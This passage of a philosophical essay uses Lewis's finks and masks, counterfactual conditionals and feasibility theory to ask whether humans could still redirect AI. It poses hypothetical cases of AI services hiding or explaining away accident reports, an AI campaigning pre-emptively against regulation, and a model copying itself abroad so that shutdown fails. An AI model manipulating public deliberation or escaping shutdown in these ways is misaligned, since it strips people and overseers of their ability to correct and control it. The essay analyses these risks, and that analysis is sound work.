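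A change of mind also requires an earlier view, and people may never have formed one about redirecting AI. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, borrows a distinction from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. People can opt for a new life by facing the decision and its alternatives, drift into it through inertia, or be converted, which, as Ji explains it, means that someone else overrides their agency. Ji argues that AI can move people towards drift or conversion while preserving the outward signs of opting, because it ranks the options and makes one future look like the realistic one. People may be satisfied with a life they drifted into, so later contentment does not show that they chose it. If a country came to depend on AI one convenient purchase at a time and never considered the alternative, its citizens might sincerely endorse the outcome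 without ever having made up their minds about redirecting AI.

It would be dangerous to discount people's opinions about AI until they pass all these tests, because anyone who lost a vote on regulation could then dismiss the majority as victims of manipulation. Quante warns that overly demanding accounts of individual autonomy end up justifying paternalism, and he prefers to treat people as autonomous unless there are grounds for a challenge. This seems the right rule for voters too. It favours the change-of-mind view, since it puts the burden of proof on those who say that AI has taken away the public's ability to choose. But the best evidence for such a challenge would often be in a company's records of what it trained its assistant to maximise and what its internal tests showed about users' opinions. If outsiders cannot see those records, the public will be treated as autonomous even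 when it isn't.

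## Whether AI influence on deliberation is a fink, a mask or a blocked choice

A voter who has changed her mind and a man with a phobia of red sweets are both unlikely to choose something, but only the man is unable to. AI's influence on what people want could resemble either case. It could also resemble the finks and masks that stop a glass from breaking. Three conditionals help to tell these possibilities apart:

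1. The execution conditional: if humans chose to redirect AI, they would succeed.
2. The choosing conditional: if humans had good reason to redirect AI, they would choose to.
3. The overall conditional: if humans had good reason to redirect AI, they would succeed.

R stands for humans having good reason to redirect AI, while D still stands for the decision and E for its taking effect. The conditionals are then D □→ E, R □→ D (the choosing conditional) and R □→ E (the overall conditional). People who take comfort from the thought that humans could still change course are probably relying on the overall conditional, since they expect humans to change course if it becomes clear that they should. But redirecting AI means carrying out a decision, so E can't happen without D, and the overall conditional can't be true unless the choosing conditional is too.

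"Good reason" here means evidence that would persuade a well-informed public whose deliberation nobody had interfered with. The cases below assume that such evidence has not yet arrived. Some people think it arrived years ago, and they can't use the choosing conditional in this form. On Stalnaker and Lewis's account, a conditional with a true antecedent is true only if its consequent is also true. So if humans already have good reason and haven't chosen, the choosing conditional is false, even if inertia stopped them and AI played no part. These people would have to ask what humans would do with stronger evidence than they have now.

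### Five cases

| Case | Execution: would they succeed if they chose to? | Choosing: would they choose to if they had good reason? | Overall: would they succeed if they had good reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A means that disappears once they decide | No | Yes | No |
| An obstructed means | No | Yes | No |
| Preferences that AI has already shaped | Yes | No | No |
| A standby intervener | Yes | No | No |
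| A capacity that only an emergency would create | No | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" in the table means "very probably". Hájek argues in *Minkish dispositions* that "if the glass were struck, it would break" is false if the glass has a 10 percent chance of surviving the blow. By that standard, hardly any conditional about politics is true.

Suppose a government depends on a cloud company to carry out a shutdown, and the company's contract lets it withdraw its services as soon as the government orders one. This is a fink, because the means can disappear when the government decides to use them. In a mask, the means remain but are obstructed, as when the government keeps its inspectors and legal powers but companies have hidden their chips where the inspectors can't find them. The conditionals have the same truth values in both cases, so we have to ask whether the government still has the means after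 it decides to tell a fink from a mask.

The row on shaped preferences applies only if people would no longer respond to good reasons. If they had changed their minds but still responded to them, the choosing conditional would be true.

The answers are the same if an intervener stands ready to prevent people from choosing to redirect AI but doesn't affect anyone's preferences. The execution conditional is true because supposing that people have chosen to redirect AI means supposing that the intervener failed to prevent the choice. The conditional would be false if the intervener were also ready to sabotage the resulting law.

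In the emergency case, a government has no power to close data centres, but a serious AI accident would lead the legislature to grant it that power within days. The accident would supply both the reason and the power, so the government would close them if there were an accident, although a decision to close them today would fail. Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* calls this a finkish lack, in which a thing lacks a disposition that the trigger itself would give it. The disposition has to arrive while the trigger can still set it off, so a legislature that needs days would be too slow for an accident that does all its damage in an hour.

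### What shaped preferences could fink or mask

When AI shapes people's preferences, the execution conditional stays true, so AI has neither finked nor masked the execution step. But it may have finked or masked people's disposition to choose for good reasons. A good reason triggers this disposition, and people show the disposition by making the decision.

Suppose people in three countries get their news from an AI service, and a serious AI accident would be a good reason to limit AI. In the first country, the service hides reports of accidents. Its readers would demand limits if they saw the reports, so the service masks their disposition to choose for good reasons. In the second, the service reports accidents accurately, then spends weeks persuading readers that accidents of that size are a normal price of progress. These readers cared about accidents beforehand but no longer do by the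 time parliament debates limits, so the service is a fink. In the third, readers have learned over twenty years to treat every accident report as scaremongering. They lost the disposition long before the accident, so there was none left to fink or mask.

The choice to limit AI could be blocked in all three countries. "Fink" and "mask" describe how AI keeps people from choosing, while "blocked choice" describes the result, so a mask can also produce a blocked choice. The remedy still depends on the mechanism. In a country where the AI service only buries reports, switching it off would soon restore the choice. In a country where it persuades readers after each accident, someone would have to switch it off before the persuasion had worked.

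A choice is blocked only if no evidence that could realistically arrive would lead people to make it, so a false choosing conditional does not by itself show that a choice is blocked. People who would ignore an accident that killed ten people might still act on one that killed a thousand. In that case AI has raised the amount of evidence they need, and many more people may die before they act, but they can still come to choose.

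### When both steps work but the whole fails

Suppose that the execution and choosing conditionals are both true. It seems to follow that the overall conditional is true, but it doesn't.

Suppose that a company keeps its most powerful AI model in one building. If the government decided today to shut the model down, the police would cut the power and the shutdown would succeed. If researchers discovered that the model had copied itself onto computers in dozens of countries, the government would decide at once to shut it down. But the same copying that prompted this decision would make the shutdown fail, because cutting the power to one building would not stop the copies elsewhere.

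Lewis traces finks to a feature of counterfactuals that he calls variable strictness. It is true that if someone struck the glass that the sorcerer is guarding, it would lose its brittle structure, and also true that if someone struck it and it kept that structure, it would break. The second supposition is more far-fetched than the first, but we can still consider it, and it leads to a different result.

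The same feature explains the escaped model. In the situation most like ours in which the government decides on a shutdown, the model is still in its building. A situation in which the model has escaped is further from ours, and the first conditional says nothing about it. In symbols, R □→ D and D □→ E do not entail R □→ E. The following pair does entail it:

R □→ D and (R ∧ D) □→ E.

Because of the added R, anyone judging whether a shutdown plan works should imagine using it in the circumstances that would give people a reason to use it, which may be much worse than today's.

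A related mistake is the conditional fallacy, which the philosopher Robert Shope identified in 1978. As *dispositions and counterfactual* (2006) explains, making a conditional's antecedent true can disturb the case the conditional was meant to describe. For example, an ideal version of a person would believe "I am ideal", but the actual person shouldn't, so it is wrong to say that people ought to believe whatever their ideal versions would believe.

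The choosing conditional is open to this fallacy if "humans had good reason" means that they know about the reason. In the country where the news service buries accident reports, people could know about an accident only if the news had got past the service. An optimist who says that these people would act if they had good reason may be right, but only because her antecedent removes the obstacle. The antecedent should instead be that the evidence exists, perhaps in a laboratory's records, while the service still controls the news.

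### Finks that act slowly or early

*Finkish Dispositions* sets out a dilemma about timing that some philosophers raise against the idea of finks. If a fink takes even a moment to work, then during that moment the thing has both the disposition and the trigger, so it should respond. If the fink takes no time, it requires instantaneous causation, which is so unlike how the world normally works that nobody should trust their intuitions about it.

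Lewis answers that many dispositions take time to produce their response. When someone touches a live wire, current starts flowing at once, but it electrocutes them only if enough flows for long enough. A fast circuit-breaker can cut the current before then, so that the wire loses its disposition to electrocute the person after the trigger but before the response. Lewis also mentions other processes that have to build up before a response occurs, such as tiny cracks spreading and vexation growing.

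Vexation is a good model for politics. After an AI accident, anger has to spread, parties have to take positions, and a bill has to pass through a legislature, which can easily take a year. A persuasion campaign that began a week after the accident would have time to remove people's concern before that concern produced a law, so a political fink can act much more slowly than a circuit-breaker.

A fink could also act before the trigger. Lewis considers a case in which an earlier event causes both the trigger and the loss of the disposition. An AI system could work like this if it tracked opinion polls, did nothing while support for restrictions stayed below 45 percent, and began campaigning against them as soon as support went higher, long before any vote.

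A defender of the simple conditional analysis can reply that when we suppose something happens at a certain time, we normally hold the actual past fixed up to that time. Reasoning backwards from the supposed event to what must have caused it is called backtracking, and the defender can insist that conditionals about dispositions don't allow it. Without backtracking, "if parliament voted for restrictions on 1 March, they would take effect" is true. Support never reached 45 percent in the actual past, so nothing triggered the AI system. We then suppose that a majority suddenly appears on 1 March, the vote passes and the restrictions take effect.

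The ban on backtracking may be right for counterfactuals, but it makes the execution conditional a poor guide here. Real majorities build up through polls, speeches and drafts, so a system that responds to these signs will have acted before the day of the vote. Frankfurt's Black similarly relies on a twitch that comes before Jones's decision. A more useful conditional has an earlier antecedent and asks whether restrictions would become law if support for them began to grow. We can answer that without backtracking, and the answer is no because the AI system would intervene.

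### Lewis's repair

Vihvelin's account of abilities borrows from the analysis of dispositions that Lewis proposed in place of the simple one. In slightly simplified wording, Lewis's analysis is:

x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has at t some intrinsic property B such that, for some later time t′, if x underwent s at t and kept B until t′, then s and x's having B would together be an x-complete cause of x's giving r.

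B is the disposition's causal basis, and t′ has to be late enough for B to have played its full part in causing the response. An x-complete cause includes everything about x that the response requires, though it may omit things outside x.

Lewis added the last requirement because of partial finkish lacks. The country in the earlier example has expert inspectors but no law that lets them into data centres. If parliament would pass such a law as soon as there was an accident, the inspectors' expertise would be one cause of a successful inspection afterwards. It would not be a complete cause as far as the country is concerned, because the country would also need the new law. On Lewis's analysis, the expertise alone does not make the country disposed to inspect data centres after an accident.

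The analysis also sorts the three countries with AI news services. For a public's disposition to choose for good reasons, B might include knowledge of earlier accidents and the habit of checking official reassurances. Readers whom the service persuades after each accident have B now. If an accident happened and they kept B, they would demand limits, so they have the disposition, but it is finkish. Readers who already dismiss every report no longer have B, so they lack the disposition.

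The buried reports are harder for the analysis to handle. If an accident happened, the readers would keep B but do nothing, because they wouldn't hear about it. So the analysis implies that they lack the disposition, although they seem capable of responding to an accident. Schlosser, in *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, raises the same objection with a sorcerer who would put a protective coating on a glass whenever someone struck it. The glass would keep its brittle structure but wouldn't break.

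Lewis would probably describe the trigger more carefully, as he did for poisons and antidotes, and say that the readers are disposed to demand limits after accidents they hear about. He suspected that the choice between this description and talk of masks might be only a matter of "book-keeping". For political purposes the careful description can mislead, because someone who knows that people would respond if they heard about an accident still knows little about what will happen after the next one.

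Hájek disagrees with Lewis about the glass under the sorcerer's protection. He accepts that it is fragile, but says it is disposed to become sturdy when struck, not to break. He thinks the everyday word "fragile" and the philosopher's formula "disposed to break when struck" describe different properties. If he is right, a public could be reasonable in the everyday sense and still not be disposed to limit AI when it has good reason to. The claims "people are still perfectly capable of judgment" and "people won't respond to the evidence" could then both be true.

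### Plum and the neuroscientists

The philosopher Derk Pereboom devised a series of stories that are relevant to how AI might influence deliberation. In each, a man called Plum decides to kill another man, White, mainly for selfish reasons.

1. The button: just before Plum starts thinking about what to do, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic. He would not have killed White without their intervention.
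2. The programming: neuroscientists design Plum at birth so that he will often reason egoistically.
3. The upbringing: Plum grows up in a community that encourages egoistic reasoning.
4. The ordinary case: nobody has manipulated Plum, but earlier causes determine his decision.

Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible for the killing when the neuroscientists press the button, and that the other stories do not differ from this one in any morally relevant way. If he is right, nobody is responsible for anything determined by earlier causes.

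Turyn replies that the button differs from the ordinary case because it masks Plum's ability to choose for reasons. Plum does still choose for reasons, which Turyn explains by saying that the button is also a mimic. He compares Plum to a swimmer in a fast current that carries her down a river along the path she would have swum anyway, with her arms and legs moving as they would have moved. She keeps her ability to swim down the river, but the current blocks it and produces the same result by another route. Plum likewise makes a decision, but his ability contributes less to it than an ordinary person's would.

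Someone could object that the neuroscientists remove Plum's ability instead of masking it. Turyn answers that Plum's own powers of reasoning clearly contribute something to his decision, which they couldn't do if he had lost them. He also considers the objection that determinism is itself a mask. If it were, the laws of nature and the circumstances would have masked a glass's fragility whenever a fragile glass luckily survived a fall. Turyn finds this absurd, since some dispositions don't show themselves every time.

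Turyn thinks nothing masks Plum's ability in the programming story. The neuroscientists shaped his character, but his decision comes entirely from the abilities he has, so he is responsible for it. Turyn adds that if the programming or the selfish upbringing interfered with Plum's reasoning while he was deciding, that would be a mask too.

An assistant that steers a voter's reasoning while she decides how to vote on AI regulation is most like the button. But the assistant only changes the odds of her decision, whereas the button guarantees Plum's decision. Since masks come in degrees, the assistant would be a weaker mask. A school tutor that teaches a whole generation to distrust regulators is more like the programming. If AI gradually changes a culture because companies profit from the change, as Kulveit and his co-authors fear, the result resembles the upbringing, except that no one intended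 it.

Much of AI's influence may fall between these cases. Suppose an assistant makes a user's reasoning about AI slightly more favourable every day for ten years. On Turyn's account, each day's interference masks her ability a little. But the habits that remain after ten years are part of her character, and when she acts on them with the assistant switched off, nothing is masking her ability. A company could therefore avoid the charge of masking people's judgment by starting early and working slowly. That seems the wrong incentive, and it counts against using Turyn's test alone to judge whether AI has interfered with a public's choices.

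Turyn's subject is blame, so his verdict on the programmed Plum also leaves open whether Plum could have come to choose differently. A generation that an AI tutor had raised to distrust regulators might be fully responsible for its votes, and yet no accident might be able to persuade it to regulate AI. The absence of a mask would then be bad news, because there would be nothing to remove that would let the generation choose regulation.

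His point about mimics applies to apparent successes. Suppose an AI company's system persuades a parliament to pass strict rules on AI, and does so because the rules would hurt the company's rivals. Parliament has made a decision and the rules take effect, so humans appear to have redirected AI. But the members' judgment, like the swimmer's strokes, played only a small part in the result. If the company's interests change, the system may persuade parliament to repeal the rules.

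People may also be responsible for a mask. Turyn imagines a paramedic who handcuffs himself to a streetlight so that he can't save someone he wants to die. The handcuffs mask his ability to help, but they don't excuse him. Turyn also contrasts a drunk driver who chose to drink with one whom others forced to drink and put behind the wheel. Ministers who let an AI system write their briefings despite warnings about its bias would be more like the driver who chose to drink.

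### When AI advisers are part of the decision-maker

So far the AI systems have been separate from the people they influence. But suppose a government uses AI advisers for all its major decisions. They summarise the evidence, forecast the effects and draft the options, and they make the government discount warnings about AI. One could say that the advisers mask the government's ability to heed these warnings, or that the government, with the advisers counted as part of it, is not disposed to heed them.

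Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, show that the answer depends on where one draws the boundary of a thing. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to melt down. Boron rods hang above it, and a fail-safe mechanism drops them into the pile if radiation rises too far. The uranium alone keeps this disposition throughout. The uranium and the raised rods together have it finkishly, because the mechanism would lower the rods. The uranium, rods and mechanism as one system are not disposed to melt down. By the same reasoning, the human officials could be disposed to heed warnings about AI while the government as a whole, including its advisers, is not.

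Handfield and Bird therefore reject intrinsic finks and masks, as Cohen and Handfield do. They compare Joon, who is lactose intolerant and adds the enzyme lactase to his milk, with Jim, whose body makes lactase. The added enzyme masks Joon's intolerance, but Jim's lactase doesn't mask anything, because he isn't lactose intolerant.

Randolph Clarke thinks intrinsic finks and masks exist. *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* (Kittle 2015) reports two of his examples. A strong man might acquire an internal property that saps his strength whenever he touches something heavy. Clarke also recalls breaking clear of the defence in a childhood game of American football and then dropping the ball before he reached the goal. He was able to score, but his own tendency to drop the ball masked that ability. Lewis took the same side, since he allowed that one thing could be disposed both to break when struck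 and not to break when struck.

Sungho Choi objected that this reasoning leads to absurd results. Aluminium has the kind of structure that makes metals disposed to rust, but it forms a protective skin on first contact with oxygen. If the skin is an intrinsic mask, aluminium is disposed to rust. By the same reasoning, a healthy bird would be disposed to fall out of the sky, and its ability to fly would mask that disposition.

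Kittle defends intrinsic finks by considering the circumstances and how reliably a disposition shows itself. A metal rod may be disposed to break when dropped in a laboratory near absolute zero but not when dropped in a kitchen, because these are two different dispositions. A bird may be disposed to fall in a vacuum, but if it would fly in 90 percent of cases in ordinary air, it would be absurd to say that it is disposed to fall there, since it would fall in at most 10 percent. Dispositions that show themselves less often can coexist in the same circumstances. A boy might count as disposed to score if he would do so on 30 percent of his runs, and as disposed to drop the ball if he would drop it on 20 percent.

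On Kittle's view, it makes sense to say that a parliament has both a disposition to heed warnings about AI and a disposition to defer to its AI advisers, as long as neither disposition is very reliable. If it would defer to them in 95 percent of cases, it could heed a warning they dismiss in at most 5 percent. It might still be disposed to heed warnings in other circumstances, such as a debate from which members had excluded the advisers. Choi (2017) replied in *Against Intrinsic Interferers* that Kittle's attempt fails and that there is no principled distinction in sight between the plausible cases and the absurd ones.

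Ashwell argues that anyone who accepts finks and masks at all should accept intrinsic ones. One of her reasons is that an internal safety device would otherwise seem pointless. Tugby (2016) takes up this reason in *On the Reality of Intrinsically Finkable Dispositions*. He imagines a robot called Batfink, which carries enough electric charge to kill anyone who touches it. A built-in device disconnects its battery whenever a living thing touches it. If Batfink is not disposed to electrocute people, it is odd that it needs the device.

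An opponent can reply that Batfink would gain the disposition if someone took the device out. Tugby answers that taking it out adds nothing to Batfink, and that a mere absence can't create a disposition, so the disposition must have been there already. He therefore proposes that a thing has a disposition despite an intrinsic fink if it has a part that we would ordinarily expect to confer the disposition, and someone could physically remove the fink without making any other positive change to the thing. Aluminium fails this test because nobody can stop it from forming its protective skin without turning it into a different material.

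Lewis would have questioned one step in this argument, since he allowed absences to be causal bases. On his view, the lack of a safety device could be part of what makes a robot dangerous. Even so, Tugby's test is a practical way to judge a government that relies on AI advisers. If the government could switch the advisers off on Friday, and its officials could assess a warning about AI on Monday with the knowledge and staff they already had, the officials had the ability all along. If the government would first have to hire analysts or teach its officials to read technical evidence, it would be adding something new, and the test gives no reason to think the officials had the ability before.

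Some influences inside a person leave abilities intact. Turyn's *On dispositional masks* gives the example of drunkenness, which interferes with what someone can do. An official's habit of trusting an AI system could be like this if a week of working without the system were enough to break the habit. It would be more like aluminium's skin if the official had never learned any other way of judging evidence.

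AI advisers might also improve a government's ability to redirect AI, though it is unclear whose ability that would be. Lewis describes a glass whose fragility has one causal basis now but would have a different one if someone struck it. The glass would break, but not in a way that showed the fragility it has now. Similarly, a government's human experts may be able to shut down a dangerous AI system today, but in a real emergency the government would hand the whole task to another AI system. The shutdown might well succeed, but that would not show that the experts could have done it themselves.

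Lewis makes a related point with Willie, a weak pacifist who is dangerous to cross because he has a very big brother. Lewis attributes the disposition that protects Willie to the brother, who has the strength and the temper. By the same reasoning, if humans could stop a dangerous AI system only because another AI system would stop it for them, the ability belongs to the second system, and humans can rely on it only while that system keeps helping them.

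## Whether humanity is the kind of agent that can choose

All three conditionals are about "humans", but in most of the examples a single voter, parliament or government makes the choice. Humanity has about eight billion members and no procedure for making a joint decision, so it is unclear what would count as humans choosing to redirect AI.

In a footnote to *Feasibility in Action and Attitude* (2007), Brennan and Southwood warn that an argument can go wrong if "we" changes its reference halfway through. "We want AI to slow down" may be true of the American public, and "we could slow it down" of a few governments and companies. It doesn't follow that anyone both wants to slow AI down and could do so.

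### Who would have to choose

The simplest answer is that "humanity" is shorthand for the governments and companies that control AI development. They have cabinets, legislatures and boards, so it is fairly clear what it means for one of them to choose. But this turns a claim about everyone into a claim about a few powerful people. The difficulty also returns on a smaller scale, because the United States and China have no shared procedure for making decisions either.

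Humanity might instead be a group agent, meaning a group that makes its own choices. Levi (1982), in *Conflict and Social Agency*, noted that economists who dislike talk of group minds still treat families and firms as choosers. He thought any system, whether a person, an automaton or a group, counts as an agent if it has beliefs, goals and choices that one can sensibly criticise as irrational. The economist James Buchanan had objected that voting and markets do not presuppose any such social entity. Levi replied that a group's choice may consist entirely of its members' choices and still be real, just as a person's choice is real even if it consists of events in the brain.

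By this standard OpenAI is an agent, since it suspended its training runs in September and people can ask whether that decision fitted its aims. Humanity probably isn't one. Some people build AI systems while others campaign against them, and nobody would call humanity inconsistent for this, though a person who did both might be called inconsistent. Wringe also assumes in *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'* that humanity is not an agent, though he allows that a world state might make it one.

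Even a group with a voting procedure can fail to choose coherently. *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, argues that an agent needs beliefs, goals and the capacity to act on them, and that majority voting can leave a group with inconsistent beliefs. Suppose three legislators agree that AI development should pause if and only if advanced AI is dangerous and a pause would work.

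| Legislator | Is advanced AI dangerous? | Would a pause work? | Should there be a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each reason for a pause, but a majority also rejects the pause. The legislators could avoid this inconsistency by voting only on the two reasons and adopting whatever follows. They would then adopt a pause that two of the three oppose. A group's choice therefore depends on its procedure as well as its members' opinions.

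Many agents may also be able to do something together without forming a group agent. In 2015 Lawford-Smith objected to attributing obligations to groups such as humanity, arguing that they lack features of real collectives. On her view, only an agent can do things in the relevant sense. Wringe replies with the case of a sinking boat. The crew could bring it to shore if it carried only the passengers who can't swim. The passengers who can swim could save it by jumping out and swimming to land, but none of them could save it alone, and there is no time to hold a meeting. Wringe thinks the swimmers can save the boat together, so they could not excuse letting it sink by saying they were unable to save it.

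Each AI company knows how to stop its own training runs, and in that respect the companies are like the swimmers. But a swimmer who jumps reaches land whatever the others do, while a company that stops alone may lose its customers without reducing the danger much.

### What it would be for humanity to try

Political philosophers have had much of the same debate about what groups can do. They ask what makes a policy feasible, often because they think nobody ought to do what isn't feasible. Southwood's *The feasibility issue* distinguishes feasibility from likelihood and cost, much as the conditional analysis distinguishes "cannot" from "will not".

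Brennan and Southwood proposed a version of the conditional analysis with a probability in it. In simplified form, it is feasible for A to bring about x if and only if

P(A brings about x | A tries to bring about x) ≥ k,

where k is some reasonable probability. In their example, going to a daughter's hockey game is feasible for a father who is too lazy to get up for it. They intend the definition to cover companies and governments too. By this definition, a pause in OpenAI's own training is feasible for OpenAI, and a pause in all training on American soil is probably feasible for the US government.

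Gilabert and Lawford-Smith use two tests in *Political Feasibility*. An outcome passes the categorical test if bringing it about is compatible with every hard constraint. *Feasibility Four Ways* (Hamlin 2017) explains a hard constraint as one that nobody can ever breach. The comparative test ranks outcomes by how likely the agents would be to succeed if they tried, given soft constraints, which vary with circumstances. A worldwide pause passes the categorical test, since no law of nature makes anyone train AI models. Its place in the ranking depends on what would happen if everyone tried to pause.

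Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, argues that conditional accounts give absurd results for large groups. Suppose the proposed action is for everyone in the world who can touch their own nose to do so next Tuesday. If they all tried, they would very probably succeed. On the conditional account, this action is therefore highly feasible, more so than a football team's plan to score a goal, which might fail even if the players tried.

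A worldwide pause is open to the same objection, because stopping a training run is easy. Suppose that twenty companies would have to stop, and that each has a 99 percent chance of managing it if it tries. If these chances are independent, the chance that all twenty would succeed is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. But if each company has only a 50 percent chance of trying, the chance that all twenty will try is about one in a million. The conditional account counts the 82 percent and ignores the one in a million. (The figures are invented. Real companies watch one another, and a treaty would be a way of making each company's decision depend on the others'.)

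The conditional account also inherits the problem of Larry's phobia, which Southwood illustrates with a strong swimmer too afraid of jellyfish to try to rescue someone. Southwood notes that treating feasibility as a disposition would avoid the problem of finks, but not this one. Southwood and Gilabert (2016) reject an attempt to explain away such cases as mistaken judgments about what is feasible.

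Stemplowska tries to solve both problems. In simplified form, she holds that a collective action is feasible if and only if there is a conceivable set of incentives, one for each person who must take part, such that:

- given those incentives, the people involved would probably try to do their parts;
- given those incentives, they would probably succeed;
- they would not need the offer of an incentive to tell them how to do their parts or that their parts were needed.

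An incentive counts even if nobody could really offer it, as with immortality. Almost everyone who refuses to support a pause is therefore unwilling rather than unable. Stemplowska also counts people as able to do something when no incentive would move them because they think it is wrong. If the head of an AI company would never agree to a pause because she thinks people would die waiting for new medicines, she still counts as able to agree to one.

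The requirement about knowledge is harder to meet. Stemplowska imagines two people in separate rooms, each with a thousand numbered buttons, who can save a life only if they press the same number. They can't communicate, so saving the life is not feasible, although pressing the buttons is easy. Governments that all wanted a pause could be in a similar position if one banned large training runs, another banned new releases and a third waited for a treaty. If a draft agreement specified a date and a limit on training, each government would know what to do. Writing a draft could therefore make a pause more feasible even before anyone signed it.

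Stemplowska discusses a related case of Estlund's about two surgeons. A patient will die unless Slice operates and Patch stitches the wound, but each is going to play golf whatever the other does. Surgery without stitching would only make the death more painful. Stemplowska thinks that saving the patient is not feasible if the surgeons can't communicate and each has good reason to expect the other to be absent. Washington and Beijing might each say that pausing alone would be pointless, but they can communicate, so they could not use this defence.

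Stemplowska's test is less helpful for judging whether AI has changed what people are able to choose. Readers who have learned from their news service to dismiss every accident report would probably still vote for limits on AI in exchange for immortality, so by her test they are able to choose limits. She accepts a similar result for someone who would approach a spider only if her child's happiness were at stake, saying that this person was able to do it all along. But people who would respond to a bribe may not respond to evidence. Those who say that humans could still change course expect people to respond to the danger itself, and her test does not show whether they would.

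### Building a group's ability from its members' abilities

Another approach starts with what each member of a group can do. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, describes four furniture removers who have dropped a piano on a child. Their company can lift the piano because each of them can lift his share. But she concludes that the German military was unable to overthrow Hitler. It had weapons, training and access to him, but there were informants everywhere and the penalty for treason was probably death, so no soldier could safely start organising a coup. Wringe answers that if each soldier had tried in the right way, they might have stopped Hitler, so in one sense they could have done so together.

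Members of a democracy are much better placed to do their parts in pausing AI. Legislators can introduce bills and engineers can refuse to start a training run, and they would usually risk losing a seat or a job, not their lives. Where officials would go to prison for proposing a pause, Lawford-Smith's reasoning suggests that they may be unable to do their parts. If they are unable, and a worldwide pause depends on them, then humanity is unable to bring one about, however free everyone else is to act.

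Her account also explains how a group can fail to act while every member has an excuse. If lifting the piano takes all four men, each must lift his share unless he reasonably believes another won't. If they all have good reason to believe this, the child may die even though none of them has failed in his duty to lift. Lawford-Smith thinks the company can then be to blame even though none of the men is. AI companies claim a similar excuse when they say they would stop if their rivals did. But on her account, a member's share of the duty includes trying to persuade the others. The excuse also works only if a pause would do no good unless every company joined. If each company that slowed down would reduce the danger a little, each should slow down whatever the others do.

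Wringe discusses a stricter account of joint ability by Felix Pinkert, on which a group can do something immediately only if there is exactly one salient way for its members to do it together and each believes that her part is necessary. Humanity doesn't meet these conditions for a pause, because there are several rival plans and many people doubt all of them. It might still be able to pause less directly, if governments could first make one plan stand out, for example by calling a conference.

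Wringe thinks that this account asks too much. Rescuers might save a whole crew one person at a time, even if none of them believed at the start that they could save everyone. Governments might bring AI under control through a series of small rules that nobody had planned as a whole. Wringe also objects that if a group's obligations depended on its members' beliefs, anyone could reduce those obligations by demoralising the others. On this account, the lab employee who told Teslo that nobody can stop superintelligence would make his claim a little more true each time he convinced someone. If Wringe is right, despair acts much like a mask, leaving the joint ability intact but keeping people from using it.

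Southwood doubts that feasibility always involves an agent. He says that whether democracy is feasible in Equatorial Guinea seems to be a different question from whether any person or group could establish it there, since it might develop gradually. Restraint in AI could likewise grow out of professional norms that nobody decided to create, though that would not be redirecting AI by collective decision. Southwood adds that many political questions are about whether a divided collection of people could become more unified. Humanity lacks a decision procedure today, but that does not settle whether governments could create one in time.

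### When a majority wants change

Some obstacles to a collective choice appear even when every voter can choose freely. Two invented examples illustrate this.

*Illustration 1: a narrow majority.* Suppose that 52 percent of voters favour a law to restrict AI and 48 percent oppose it. A campaign against the law leads three in every 100 voters to switch from support to opposition, and nobody switches the other way. The law now fails by 49 percent to 51, although 97 of every 100 voters kept their opinion. The three who switched may simply have heard a good argument. An influence much too weak to control any individual can therefore decide what the group does.

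The group may still be able to choose the law, since a shift of two points would restore the majority. The situation would be worse if an AI company could repeat the campaign whenever support rose above half, because the public would then face a standby intervener even though no single voter did. A campaign that can reliably move opinion by s points can defeat any majority smaller than 50 + s percent.

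*Illustration 2: a divided majority.* Suppose 35 percent of voters most want a pause, 30 percent most want licensing, and 35 percent want no change. Then 65 percent want change, but no option has a majority. If 1 percent of voters switched from the pause to no change, that option would win an election decided by first choices, with 36 percent of the vote.

The voters' second choices determine what they could agree on. If supporters of a pause prefer licensing to no change, and opponents of change prefer licensing to a pause, licensing would beat either alternative by 65 to 35 in a direct vote. A legislature that held such votes could therefore reach a decision that an ordinary election would not.

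But suppose that supporters of a pause think weak licensing would be worse than no change, because it would take the pressure off the industry. Suppose also that supporters of licensing prefer a pause to no change, while opponents of change still prefer licensing to a pause. Then a pause beats no change by 65 to 35, no change beats licensing by 70 to 30, and licensing beats a pause by 65 to 35. Whatever the legislature adopts, a large majority would prefer something else. Each person ranks the three options consistently, but the majority votes do not produce a consistent ranking for the group.

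The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of several reasonable-seeming conditions at once. Levi questions Arrow's assumption that a rational agent must settle its conflicts of value before choosing, and doubts that even individuals must do this. Someone can take a job without deciding whether pay matters more than free time. A legislature could likewise adopt licensing for two years while its members still disagreed about what was best.

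The divided majority resembles an example by the philosopher Anthony Kenny, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. Given an ordinary pack of cards, face down, Kenny can pick a card that is red or black, but he can't pick a red one on request or a black one on request. So

Can(S, A or B) does not entail Can(S, A) or Can(S, B).

This is a problem for the idea that being able to do something just means doing it in some suitable possible situation. In any situation where Kenny picks a card, it is either red or black, so he would count as able to pick a card of that colour. Counterfactuals do not have this problem, because "If he picked a card, it would be red or black" can be true even if neither "If he picked a card, it would be red" nor "If he picked a card, it would be black" is true.

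The voters would be in Kenny's position if a referendum could bind the government to adopt either a pause or licensing and let a commission choose between them. If all 65 percent supported it, they could ensure that one of the two was adopted, but not determine which. Without such a referendum they are worse off than Kenny, because nobody can enact change in general. "We could still change course" may be true in Kenny's sense even if people can't choose any particular course, and some courses might do little to make AI safer.

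### Opinion and decision in late 2026

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reported that 64 percent of US adults held this view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 percent said AI was developing too slowly. A campaign would have to move opinion by more than 14 points to bring the 64 percent below half. But someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may favour a pause, licensing, or no new law.

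People who want a halt already have a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain precursor traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Casar has since called a narrower measure a priority for the next Congress, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026). That measure would ban recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.

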